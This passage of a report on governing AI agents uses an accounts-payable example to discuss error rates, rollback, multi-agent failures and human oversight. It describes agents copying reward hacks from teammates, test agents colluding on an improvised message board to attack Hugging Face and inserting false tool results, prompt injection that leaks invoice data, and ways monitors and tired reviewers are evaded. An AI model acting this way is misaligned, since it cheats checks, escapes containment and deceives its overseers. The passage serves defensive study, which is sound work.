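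The multiplication assumes independence, as *p*ⁿ does. If staff check tomorrow's payments against the ledger, they will see the same wrong details in both places, so they will cancel almost nothing. The 20% becomes nearly 100%, and the company has a loss every five months. The branch through the agent's notes is harder to add up, because one misreading can cause many later errors.

### Estimating the probabilities

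The company can measure some of these numbers. If the agent misreads ten of 1,000 past invoices, its true error rate is probably between 0.5% and 1.8%. Only about one of those ten errors would get past the order check, which is too few to estimate the check's miss rate. The company could instead plant 200 errors in test invoices. If the check missed 20 of them, its true miss rate would probably be between 6% and 15%. Old accounts would show how often suppliers return overpayments.

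Nobody can confirm the final figure in a reasonable time. To be 95% confident that losses occur in fewer than one in 25,000 invoices, the company would need about 75,000 invoices without a loss, which would take more than six years. The company will have replaced the model long before then. Given Zhao's results, an error rate measured on single invoices may also understate the rate for an agent that works through long batches.

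Past rates are even less useful for predicting fraud, because a criminal who finds a weakness will use it repeatedly. Asking a model to estimate the missing numbers isn't safe. Koch cites a study, WebGuard, in which leading models predicted the outcomes of actions on websites with less than 60% accuracy.

The graph may also lack a branch, because an agent can combine permitted tool calls in ways nobody foresaw. The company should therefore use the graph mainly for its structure. Even without exact probabilities, the structure shows that the money becomes hard to recover once the bank sends it, and that staff who check against the ledger add little protection. The company can use rough probability ranges for the branches it has tested and mark the others as unknown, in line with NIST's Measure 1.1.

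### Plan checks, rollback and compensating actions

Some controls work even when the probabilities are unknown. One is to check the agent's plan before the agent starts on it. Software could reject any plan that changes a supplier's bank details and then pays that supplier, and could check again whenever the agent revises its remaining steps. A person might also review the plan.

According to Koch, the rules best suited to enforcement before an action are clear, depend on facts that software can check in advance, and prevent mistakes that are hard to undo. One such rule for a purchasing agent is "only approved vendors may receive purchase orders." Ranking suppliers fairly takes judgment, so Koch leaves that requirement to audits and human review.

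The order of steps matters too. Suppose an invoice takes 20 steps, the agent has a 99% chance of getting each one right, and the payment is step 8. There is an 11% chance that at least one of the 12 remaining steps will fail after the money has gone. If the payment comes last, the company will still have its money when the agent or its software notices a failure. The company could also hold the day's payments until evening, so that software can check the whole batch for duplicates first. Putting the payment last doesn't help with errors that nobody notices, and some jobs don't allow it, such as an order that a supplier won't ship until it has been paid.

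Rollback means returning a system to an earlier state. To undo the effects of the misread order number, the company would reverse the ledger entry, reopen order 10827 and delete any note the agent had made from the misreading. It would also have to find every later action that relied on the entry, so the log should record which data each step used. If the company corrects the ledger but leaves the note, the agent may make the same mistake next month.

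Nobody can roll back a payment that has reached another company's account. Under Manage 1.3, NIST's subcategory on responses to high-priority risks, the Berkeley profile recommends handling such cases with compensating actions, which make up for an earlier action without undoing it. A company that paid a supplier $2,900 twice could ask for a refund or deduct the amount from the supplier's next invoice.

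The compensation can also go wrong. If the agent asks for a refund and also deducts $2,900 from the next invoice, the supplier loses money. Each correction should carry the reference number of the payment it corrects, so that software can reject a second correction for the same payment. A clerk or a fixed program is also a safer choice for making the correction than the agent that made the mistake, especially if nobody yet knows why the mistake happened.

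The harm may fall on someone outside the company. If the agent rejects a supplier's genuine invoice as a duplicate, the supplier gets its money late and may have to borrow in the meantime. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (Simons, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) has sixteen indicators, most of them drawn from the Berkeley profile's high-priority recommendations. One covers procedures that "reverse, repair, or compensate for harms" and restore the people affected, including those outside the company.

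Simons and colleagues applied the indicators to 21 public Microsoft documents and found serious research on reversibility but no binding commitment to it. The documents mostly use "remediation" in the cybersecurity sense of fixing systems, and rarely to mean making amends to anyone an agent has harmed. Microsoft may have procedures that it doesn't publish. A company that buys an agent can still ask for such procedures in the contract, including who pays for corrections and how soon the vendor must hand over the logs needed to trace an error.

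## Risks from agents interacting with one another

Agents that pass separate tests can still fail when they work together. In the accounts-payable system, the sub-agent rarely misreads an invoice, and the main agent pays only after the sub-agent reports a match with an order. The system can still pay a bad invoice because the main agent treats the sub-agent's report as fact. Separate tests can miss this failure because they cover inputs the testers chose, while in use many of an agent's inputs come from other agents.

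Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report from the Cooperative AI Foundation, sort failures between agents into three types according to the agents' goals:

- **Miscoordination:** agents with the same goal fail to cooperate. For example, two payment agents see the same unpaid invoice, and both pay it.
- **Conflict:** agents with different goals fail to cooperate. A supplier's billing agent keeps resending a disputed invoice, and the customer's agent keeps rejecting it.
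- **Collusion:** agents cooperate where people don't want them to. The pricing agents of two competing suppliers keep their prices high.

They also name seven risk factors behind these failures. Agents may hold private information, face training or competition that rewards bad behaviour, react to one another in unstable ways, or have no reason to trust one another's promises. The remaining factors are network effects, security threats specific to groups of agents, and emergent agency (goals or abilities that a group has but its members lack). Network effects include errors that pass from agent to agent, and the security threats include malicious instructions that spread the same way. Both can spread whatever the agents' goals are, as long as the agents read and trust one another's messages.

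### False outputs that become inputs

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, planted one false statement, a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved, in groups of agents built with six popular software frameworks. They counted an agent as adopting the error if its output repeated or relied on the notice. In five of the six frameworks, every agent had adopted the error by the end, even in some groups that included a reviewer.

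In star-shaped groups, where a central agent (the hub) passes work to the others (the workers), how far an error spread depended heavily on where it entered. An error planted in the hub reached every agent in both star-shaped frameworks. An error planted in a worker reached only 15.9% of agents in one framework and 9.7% in the other, because it had to get past the hub first.

Xie and colleagues model this spread in the same way as an infection. If *sᵢ*(*t*) is the probability that agent *i* holds the error in round *t*, then:

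*sᵢ*(*t* + 1) = (1 − *δ*) *sᵢ*(*t*) + (1 − *sᵢ*(*t*)) [1 − ∏(1 − *β sⱼ*(*t*))]

Here *β* is the chance that one message passes the error on, *δ* is the chance that an agent drops the error in a given round, and the product covers every agent *j* whose messages agent *i* reads. For groups in which all the agents talk to one another, the researchers' best fit was a *β* of 0.37 and a *δ* of 0.025. An agent that reads a message from one agent with the error has a 37% chance of adopting it in the next round, and one that reads messages from three such agents has a 75% chance (1 − 0.63³). Once an agent has adopted the error, it has only a 2.5% chance of dropping it each round.

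These results probably overstate how easily an ordinary mistake spreads, because the researchers planted the notice in the first agent's system-level instructions, which models are trained to follow. In a separate test, a bare false claim inserted as an ordinary message usually failed to reach the group's final result. In LangChain, for example, it succeeded in 3.3% of runs on one type of task and in none on the other two. When the same kind of claim appeared to come from someone in authority, it succeeded in at least 85% of runs in five of the six frameworks. A sub-agent's report that an invoice "matches the order" may have some of that authority, since the main agent has no reason to doubt it.

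*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares ways of arranging agents by testing 260 combinations of model, arrangement and benchmark. Each group of agents had the same tools, prompts and total computing budget as a single agent.

| Arrangement | How the agents work | Tasks completed | Extra turns | Error amplification in the agents' traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
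| Single | One agent does everything | 46.6% | None | 1.0 |
| Independent | Agents work apart, and software joins their answers without comparing them | 37.0% | 58% | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | Agents debate with one another | 47.7% | 263% | 7.8 |
| Centralised | One agent assigns the work and checks the results | 46.3% | 285% | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | A central agent, with some direct contact between the others | 45.2% | 515% | 5.1 |

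The last column estimates, from the text the agents generated, how much extra work their failures caused. The figure of 17.2 for independent agents doesn't mean that they gave 17 times as many wrong answers. They failed at 63% of tasks, compared with 53% for a single agent, a ratio of about 1.2. Once Kim and colleagues took their other measures into account, error amplification had no statistically significant effect on performance.

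The independent agents also never read one another's work, so their poor result isn't evidence that errors spread from agent to agent. It does show the harm in combining answers that nobody has checked.

Both studies support putting a checker at the centre of a group, though a central agent that adopts an error can pass it to everyone. A company should therefore do most of its checking there. Xie and colleagues tested checking software that splits each message into separate claims and compares them with claims it has already confirmed. It sends contradictions back for correction and either labels unknown claims as uncertain or looks for evidence. In its middle setting, it looks for evidence only when the claim comes from an influential agent. The software kept the error out of the final result in at least 89% of runs.

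### Malicious instructions that spread

According to PPC Land, the Berkeley profile compares malicious prompts passed between agents to a computer worm. An attacker may be able to reach only one agent, such as the one that reads a company's email. If that agent passes on the attacker's instructions, they can reach agents with more authority.

*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested, in two settings, whether beliefs and instructions spread between AI agents. In the first, six agents worked on a shared coding project, and the researchers gave one of them a belief and instructions to spread it. Some beliefs were harmless, such as a love of whales, and others harmful, such as the idea that AI should dominate people. In the second, agents met in pairs, exchanged messages and then lost their memory of the conversation, so an instruction could survive only if an agent saved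 it to a file. Some of these instructions were to take an action, such as deleting a user's files.

Harmful beliefs spread less well than harmless ones, and the results depended heavily on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 both resisted the harmful belief in the first setting. In the second, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to pass on any of the instructions, but GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. A company therefore can't assume that a more capable model is safer.

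The spread also depended on where an agent saved the instructions. Some agents put them in a file that the software loads into the agent's standing instructions at the start of every session. These agents infected the next agent 55% of the time. Agents that saved them anywhere else did so 17% of the time, mostly because they never brought the subject up again. An instruction keeps spreading if each infected agent infects more than one other on average, which takes two meetings per agent at the 55% rate and six at the 17% rate. A company can make spread much harder by preventing agents from editing their own standing instructions.

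The simplest defence was a paragraph in the agent's instructions warning about self-spreading ideas. It stopped the spread almost completely, even when the researchers searched for new messages to get past it. Some warned agents persuaded infected ones to delete the self-spreading instructions.

Papadopoulos and colleagues call the risk real but currently limited. They had to refine their messages over many rounds of automated trial and error, and the same method failed when agents communicated through a simulated social network. On Moltbook, a real social network for agents, they found several attempts to spread such messages, but none was very successful.

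### Miscoordination and conflict

Dividing a task among agents adds opportunities for misunderstanding. Kim and colleagues counted misread messages, clashes over who should do what, and agents working from different versions of the facts. The rate of these failures was 1.8% in centralised groups, 3.2% in decentralised groups and 12.4% in hybrid groups, which had the most complicated rules for communication.

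Agents can also waste effort without making any mistake. In one benchmark, agents craft objects in the video game Minecraft. A single agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials into place and crafted the object in three turns. A centralised group assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to separate agents, although only the crafting job was necessary. Every kind of group did worse than a single agent on this benchmark, by 39% to 70%. But on financial analysis, where agents could research different questions at the same time, centralised groups did 81% better than a single agent.

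Part of the loss in Minecraft comes from the study's design, which made a group share the computing budget that a single agent had to itself. The contrast is still useful for deciding how to divide work. Several agents can easily split up the reading of fifty invoices. But one invoice has to be matched, recorded and paid in that order, so dividing those steps among agents adds messages without saving much time. If a company uses several payment agents, its software should let only one of them claim each invoice, which would prevent the double payment in the first example.

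There is less experimental evidence about conflict. The Berkeley profile warns that agents rewarded only for outperforming their peers may learn to sabotage them or misallocate resources. Papadopoulos and colleagues saw something similar with a different cause. In runs with harmful beliefs, agents using Gemini 3 Flash often discussed converting or "purging" agents that hadn't joined them, but seldom did anything truly harmful. These agents were colluding with some agents and in conflict with others, so one incident can belong to two of the types Hammond and colleagues describe.

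### Cheating that spreads by example

Hammond and colleagues discuss collusion mainly in competitive settings such as markets. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) uses a broader definition, in which agents coordinate to get around safety constraints that apply to each of them. Agents may not need to coordinate to get around constraints. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, found that many will break a rule after seeing that a teammate has broken it.

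Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded. Vaid ran 17 experiments and committed to a written plan before each one. Every agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would always fail. The agents had instructions not to write code just to satisfy the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An honest agent could therefore either submit correct code that failed the faulty test or report the fault.

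In Vaid's experiment, 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of everyone's code. Software labelled each submission in the record "accepted" or "rejected". Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

In the first round, 33% of team members cheated, although the record was still empty and they had no example to follow. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team's instructions saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Of the single agents given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents when Vaid removed it from a team's instructions.

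Labels also had a large effect. Copying fell from 96% to 68% with an added note that an audit had reversed the acceptance. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them (34%) still cheated. Vaid concludes that rejection gives only partial protection. The 34% is hard to interpret, though, because about as many agents (33%) cheated with an empty record. The reviewer may have removed most of the bad example's effect and left the cheating that would have happened without it.

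The largest experiment used 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the unlabelled work of six neighbours. Vaid planted one cheater in each network, along with 64 honest agents. The share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When the honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, cheating stayed at 12%. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

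The choice of model again made a large difference. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. About 80% of the study's 20,111 agents ran on one model, gpt-5.6-luna, and that total counts an agent once for each round it worked. Honest work could never pass in these experiments, but most accounts-payable work can succeed honestly, so the results apply best to exceptions, such as an invoice that matches no order. If one agent clears such an invoice by attaching it to an unrelated order, and the ledger marks it "approved", other agents that consult the ledger may do the same.

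### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how the agents behaved. They had more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning.

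According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skills and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents given those tasks began looking for ways to cheat. Some of them noticed signs of other agents in an internal service they all used, and they turned it into a message board. About 1,200 agents took part, and about 700 of them joined an attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the test's automated scorer worked.

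The agents organised themselves to a surprising degree. One acted as a coordinator and, while active, sent about 10% of all assignments on the board. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had received work that originated with the coordinator. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. METR found that the agents together reached milestones none could have reached alone, which is what Hammond and colleagues mean by emergent agency.

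This was collusion in the broader sense. Many of the 1,200 agents were already trying to cheat when they found the board, so the incident doesn't show that safe agents became dangerous by meeting. Contact with others gave them more ways to cheat and a much larger target.

The investigators used AI agents to analyse most of the transcripts, although they describe these agents as often unreliable. Their data also lacked a small part of the relevant activity. About 7% of the transcripts contained false tool results that the agents had inserted, although all those the investigators saw were minor. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood investigator, notes that the agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards from the investigation. The investigation therefore gives a better account of what the agents did than of why nothing stopped them.

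### Matching controls to failures

CSA's draft and the Berkeley profile recommend five controls that bear on these failures.

| Control | Proposed by | Main failure it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Topology analysis | CSA, in AG-MP.3 | False outputs and malicious instructions that spread |
| Testing the whole system | Berkeley | Failures that appear only in a group |
| Limits on what agents share | Berkeley | Collusion through hidden channels |
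| Separate channels for agent traffic | Berkeley | Malware and breakdowns that spread to other systems |
| Incentives that discourage sabotage | Berkeley | Conflict |

A group's topology is the pattern of which agents pass information to which others. The company could diagram this pattern for its accounts payable agents, mark the ones that many others depend on, and add anything the agents share, such as the ledger and the notes about suppliers. The diagram would show which agents to stop if one were compromised.

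Xie and colleagues use such diagrams to calculate whether an error will tend to grow at first. It will if *β* × *ρ* is greater than *δ*, where *ρ* (the spectral radius) measures how strongly the connections feed back on themselves. In a group of six agents that all read one another, *ρ* is 5. With the fitted values, *β* × *ρ* is 1.85, far above the *δ* of 0.025. In a strict one-way chain, *ρ* is zero, so the test predicts no growth, but an error can still travel from the first agent to the last. The company should therefore also count how many others each agent can reach.

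OpenAI intended no connections between the agents, so a topology analysis that covered only intended connections would have missed the Hugging Face message board. The analysis would have needed to include every service the agents shared. There is also no good evidence that rearranging the connections would have stopped the cheating in Vaid's networks. Cheating reached 26% of agents in networks where an agent's neighbours were also connected to one another and 34% where Vaid had shuffled the links, but the experiment had little statistical power to detect a difference.

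Testing agents together can reveal behavior that doesn't appear when they are tested alone. According to PPC Land, the Berkeley profile recommends comparing a group's performance with that of individual agents working on parts of the same task, and looking for harm that develops over several stages. Testers who examined Vaid's agents one at a time would have seen 7% of them cheat and missed the 94% rate in groups. They could also have missed the problem when testing groups. When Vaid gave teams an empty record, none of the 155 agents in teams of seven cheated, and only two of the 159 in teams of 256 did. Testers would have had to plant a bad example to find the problem. Test environments also need strong containment, because the Hugging Face attack began during a test.

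The Berkeley profile recommends limiting what agents can share so that they can't communicate covertly. Such limits could also stop malicious instructions, since a sub-agent that can only fill in fixed fields has nowhere to write a persuasive message. But these limits wouldn't have stopped the cheating in Vaid's experiments, because the agents copied it from the work itself, which a team has to share.

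Limiting communication between agents can also block useful warnings. In one of Vaid's experiments, a warning from an honest agent in the team chat cut the number of cheaters from 54 of 84 to 18. Once the cheat had been labelled "accepted" in the record, the same kind of warning had much less effect, and 82% of agents still cheated. Agents therefore need a way to report problems early, even if the company restricts all their other communication with one another.

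Keeping agents' traffic on channels separate from a company's other systems makes malware or a breakdown among the agents less likely to spread. But the agents could still pass one another a false invoice match or a malicious instruction through the approved channel. Strict isolation might have kept the agents' attack from reaching Hugging Face, but the investigation doesn't show whether it would have, because it didn't cover OpenAI's safeguards.

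In both the cheating in Vaid's experiments and the Hugging Face attack, the agents were trying to satisfy an automated check, and helping or copying other agents made that easier. Incentives against sabotage would have made no difference, because the agents weren't trying to beat one another. Vaid recommends that software mark work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. In accounts payable, the ledger should mark a payment "approved" only after the payment has been checked against the original invoice, and the agents shouldn't be able to see or edit that check. Vaid didn't try hidden tests, or test whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would stop agents from copying them.

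None of the five controls covers the choice of model, which made some of the largest differences in these studies. But a model that behaves well in one experiment may not do so in another. Vaid cites a study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats from teammates' code far more often than GPT-5.5 did, whereas Vaid's own results for the two companies' models would suggest the opposite. A company choosing between models should compare them in its own group of agents, with a bad example already in the shared record.

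## Human oversight of long-running tasks

Companies usually rely on people to catch the mistakes that software rules miss. In the simplest arrangement, a person approves every tool call before it runs, which is practical for an agent that takes ten actions a day.

Having a person check every call isn't practical for a company with 200 agents that each make 50 calls an hour. At three minutes per check, those 10,000 calls would keep 500 reviewers busy without a break. About 45 reviewers could cover the work if they spent only 16 seconds on each call, but they would miss a lot.

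### Why people approve bad actions

A person reviewing an agent's request for permission often can't tell what the action will do. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example close to accounts payable. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. Later, the agent asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look normal, so a reviewer who sees only this request has no reason to refuse it.

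Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer used one of four approval screens.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the tool call as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
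| The user's original instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around a statement of the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Organising it better may have helped too, but the difference between the last two screens could be due to chance. The volunteers also had an easier job than most reviewers, because half the requests were unsafe. In real work, a reviewer may see thousands of safe requests for each unsafe one.

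People do much worse when danger is rare. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Partway through a session, each of 1,053 paid testers saw one permission prompt containing a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Employees may be more careful, because the testers weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose.

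Anthropic also reports that Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. This is weaker evidence of carelessness, since most commands are safe and even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them. The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes. Some of those rejections probably reflect taste, but the higher rate suggests that people engage more with a plan than with a single command.

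Some users stop reviewing an agent's actions altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files. Failures of user review contributed to 105 of them, and in 80 of those the user had let the agent act without asking for approval. Approval prompts that people couldn't interpret contributed to 31.

Supervising agents for a long time may also make people worse at it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies what the psychologist Bainbridge called the "irony of automation" in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets and the less prepared they are when it fails. A clerk who has spent a year approving correctly matched invoices may be slow to recognise a forged one. The paper draws largely on research into other kinds of automation and AI tools, so it isn't clear how quickly this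 happens to people who supervise agents.

### How people supervise agents in practice

Experienced users are more likely to let an agent work without approving each action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it 750 times did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns (each lasting from when the agent starts working until it stops), compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic attributes this to experienced users watching the work and stepping in when it goes wrong.

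Claude Code also stops on its own to ask questions, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it stops to ask more often than users interrupt it.

These figures don't show whether people intervened in time to prevent harm. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections, and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Software development also suits this kind of supervision because programmers can test code before they release it, which the accounts-payable agent's supervisor can't do with a payment.

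Anthropic argues that rules requiring people to approve every action would add friction without necessarily making agents safer. It sells agents, so it has an interest in looser rules, but the evidence on inattentive reviewers supports its argument. The case for requiring approval of the few irreversible actions is much stronger. Only 0.8% of the tool calls Anthropic sampled appeared to be irreversible. At that rate, the 200 agents would make 80 such calls an hour, enough work for four reviewers.

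Asking users to write rules in advance has its own problems. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for.

- People who approved or denied every action blocked 59.6% of the excess actions.
- People who decided only the cases that an AI model referred to them blocked 53.9%.
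- People who first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action blocked about 40%.

The last group chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the excess actions they were asked about. The AI model's results are a warning for any system that passes difficult cases to people, because users approved 46% of the excess actions even though the model referred all seven to them. Not all of those approvals were necessarily mistakes, since some people may have been happy to have the assistant buy $12 travel insurance or call the airport.

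### Checkpoints and tiers in the Berkeley profile

According to PPC Land, the Berkeley profile acknowledges that agents will take too many actions, too quickly, for people to review directly, so it recommends choosing when people should get involved. Under Map 3.5, NIST's subcategory on human oversight, it proposes checkpoints, where an agent must stop or a person must review its work before it continues. Stanford Law School describes checkpoints triggered by a quantity, such as the time an agent has worked unsupervised or the number of calls it has made to other software, and checkpoints triggered by an event, such as a request outside the agent's predefined scope.

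A limit on quantity works even if nobody has foreseen the problem. An agent that stops after every 50 calls can make at most 50 bad ones before someone checks its work. But the limit is not based on risk, so the fiftieth call might be a harmless search and the twelfth a payment. An event trigger can stop the agent at the risky call if someone thought to include that type of call.

Confirming every step of a long task is tedious, but confirming only at the end can mean starting again. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) treats the timing of checks as a scheduling problem and presents a model for choosing points in between. In a test with 48 people, tasks took 13.5% less time with intermediate checks than with a single check at the end, and 81% of participants preferred the intermediate checks.

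A simplified calculation shows how the interval depends on the error rate. Suppose a check takes *c* minutes, the agent makes an error every *m* minutes on average, and each check finds any error. The agent then redoes all its work from the error onwards. If checks are *T* minutes apart, an error wastes about *T*/2 minutes, and the time lost per minute of work is:

*c*/*T* + *T*/(2*m*)

The total time lost to checking an agent's work and redoing work after errors is lowest when the interval between checks is *T* = √(2*cm*), where *c* is the length of a check and *m* is the average time between errors. If a check takes three minutes and the agent makes one error every ten hours, the best interval is one hour. The formula treats the reviewer's time and the agent's as equally valuable. It also counts only wasted time and leaves out harm that can't be undone, so irreversible actions need their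 own checkpoints, however rarely the agent makes mistakes.

According to PPC Land, the profile also recommends three tiers of review. Automated monitoring covers routine actions, people review anomalies and high-stakes decisions, and a senior oversight committee handles the most critical issues. Simons and colleagues include tiered oversight as one of their indicators and define it as sending high-risk decisions to human reviewers instead of letting software execute them.

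### Guardian agents

For the first tier, the profile suggests "guardian" agents, AI systems that monitor other agents in real time, in settings where the stakes are lower. Claude Code's auto mode is a working example of the idea. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how it handles each action:

1. Fixed rules allow actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, and edits within the project's own folder.
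2. A model makes a quick decision on every other action, with instructions to block it if in doubt.
3. If the quick decision is to block, the model considers the action again and reasons through it.
4. If the model still blocks the action, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer approach.
5. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software stops the agent and asks a person.

A guardian can remain effective throughout a long task. Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's test with 1,053 people, and its performance didn't decline in longer sessions. The software developer Simon Willison accepts that this is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but points out that it still lets through 11%. Human review would have done little to close that gap, since the testers caught only six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed.

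An agent might persuade its guardian that a dangerous action is safe, or a malicious instruction might influence both. Anthropic's guardian therefore sees only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, not the agent's explanations or tool results. This makes the guardian harder to manipulate, but it also keeps the guardian from seeing where information came from. Such a guardian could see the accounts-payable agent paying a new bank account without seeing that the account number came from a stranger's email.

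Hossain and colleagues' monitor could fill that gap, because it records which data went into each file. In a separate test, it detected 89.2% of 120 requests that broke the user's rules. When it was set to block actions, one agent's rate of harmful results fell from 43.3% to 5.0%. A company could use a monitor like this to trace bank details and a guardian to judge whether an action fits the user's instructions.

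Guardians also make mistakes about what the user has authorised. Anthropic tested its system on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone too far, and the system missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the guardian identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a request to tidy up a proposed code change doesn't authorise an agent to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to live systems, consistent with the Berkeley profile's advice to use guardians where the stakes are lower.

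### How many alerts people can handle

If the company's monitor refers 1% of the 200 agents' calls to people, they have 100 calls to review each hour. At three minutes each, those reviews fully occupy five reviewers. The company would need more than five in practice, because reviewers with no spare time can't clear the backlog from a busy hour. If the agents run day and night, keeping even five reviewers on duty takes 21 people working 40 hours a week. If the reviewers then pass 1% of their cases to the senior committee, it receives 168 cases a week.

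Most of the alerts will be false. If *p* is the share of calls that are harmful, *s* the share of harmful calls the monitor catches and *f* the share of harmless calls it wrongly flags, then:

share of alerts that are real = *ps* / [*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*]

Suppose a monitor checks 10,000 calls an hour, and one call in 10,000 is harmful. If the monitor catches 90% of harmful calls and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, each hour it produces an average of 0.9 real alerts and about 100 false ones, so about one alert in 112 is real. A reviewer who handles 20 alerts an hour will see a real one every five or six hours on average.

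The reviewer then has to recognise the harmful call. If reviewers did as well as Hossain and colleagues' volunteers who used the best screen, the monitor and reviewers together would stop 68% of harmful calls, but would also refuse about 14 legitimate calls an hour. If reviewers did only as well as Anthropic's testers, the monitor and reviewers together would stop 12% of harmful calls.

The table shows how much the choice of monitor matters by applying Anthropic's published error rates to the same 10,000 calls an hour, again assuming that one of them is harmful.

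| Monitor | Harmful calls caught | Harmless calls flagged | Alerts an hour | Real alerts | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 90% | 1% | 101 | 1 in 112 | 5 |
| Anthropic's quick decision only | 93.4% | 8.5% | 851 | 1 in 911 | 43 |
| Anthropic's full process | 83% | 0.4% | 41 | 1 in 49 | 2 |

The second look cuts the number of alerts by 95%, but it lets more harmful calls through. Anthropic further reduces the human workload by sending most blocked actions back to the agent, so after a false alarm the agent usually tries again without involving a reviewer.

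Referring more actions to people can make a system less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes in the first 25 reviews, after which reliability falls by two percentage points with each further review, to a minimum of 20%. The simulation used 125 coding actions, many of them chosen because they were hard to judge. When the system referred every action to the reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when it referred 64% of actions.

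Attackers could exploit this by wearing the reviewer out. In another of Turan's simulations, an attacker hid one malicious action behind 50 harmless ones. The attack succeeded 40% of the time when the system referred 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, but never when it referred 26%. A fraudster could try the same thing by sending the company dozens of odd but harmless invoices before a forged one. Turan assumed how quickly the reviewer tires, so the exact percentages aren't a guide for setting up a real system. But the decline among Anthropic's testers, from 17% to 5%, suggests the basic effect is real.

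### Do the checkpoints come too late?

Stanford's critique objects that the Berkeley profile's checkpoints review what has happened instead of controlling what may happen. An agent might search, retrieve data, delegate a task and revise its work in one continuous run. By the time it reaches a threshold, "the consequential decisions have already been made". The critique favours an approval gate, where a person must authorise certain sensitive actions before the agent can take them.

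This is a good objection to limits on time or number of calls. If the accounts-payable agent stops after 50 calls and sends a bad payment on the twelfth, the reviewer finds out after the money has gone. The objection is much weaker against event triggers. An out-of-scope request is a tool call, so the agent's scaffolding can hold it until someone answers. According to the critique, agents also don't work in separate steps where a checkpoint would fit, but its own approval gate needs the same kind of pause.

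Other parts of the Berkeley profile call for checks before an agent acts. PPC Land reports that the profile recommends validating an agent's plan before execution and having a person approve any external communication. It also recommends mandatory human review triggered by high-risk or anomalous actions, although that wording doesn't specify whether the review comes before or after the action. The objection therefore applies more to threshold checkpoints than to the profile as a whole.

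An approval gate doesn't guarantee a good decision, either. In a study by Hossain and colleagues, volunteers who reviewed requests before the agent acted approved 55% of the unsafe ones when they saw only a short description. They did better when they could see the agent's earlier steps. A reviewer at a gate therefore needs some of the same history that a retrospective check would examine.

Whether a check comes in time also depends on which action it is meant to control. If payments are scheduled for the next day, an evening review comes after the agent's decision but before any money leaves the company.

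### Checkpoints for the accounts-payable agent

Feng and colleagues leave open the question of when an agent should consult its user. For the accounts-payable agent, the answer can depend mainly on which actions are hard to undo.

| Trigger | What happens | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
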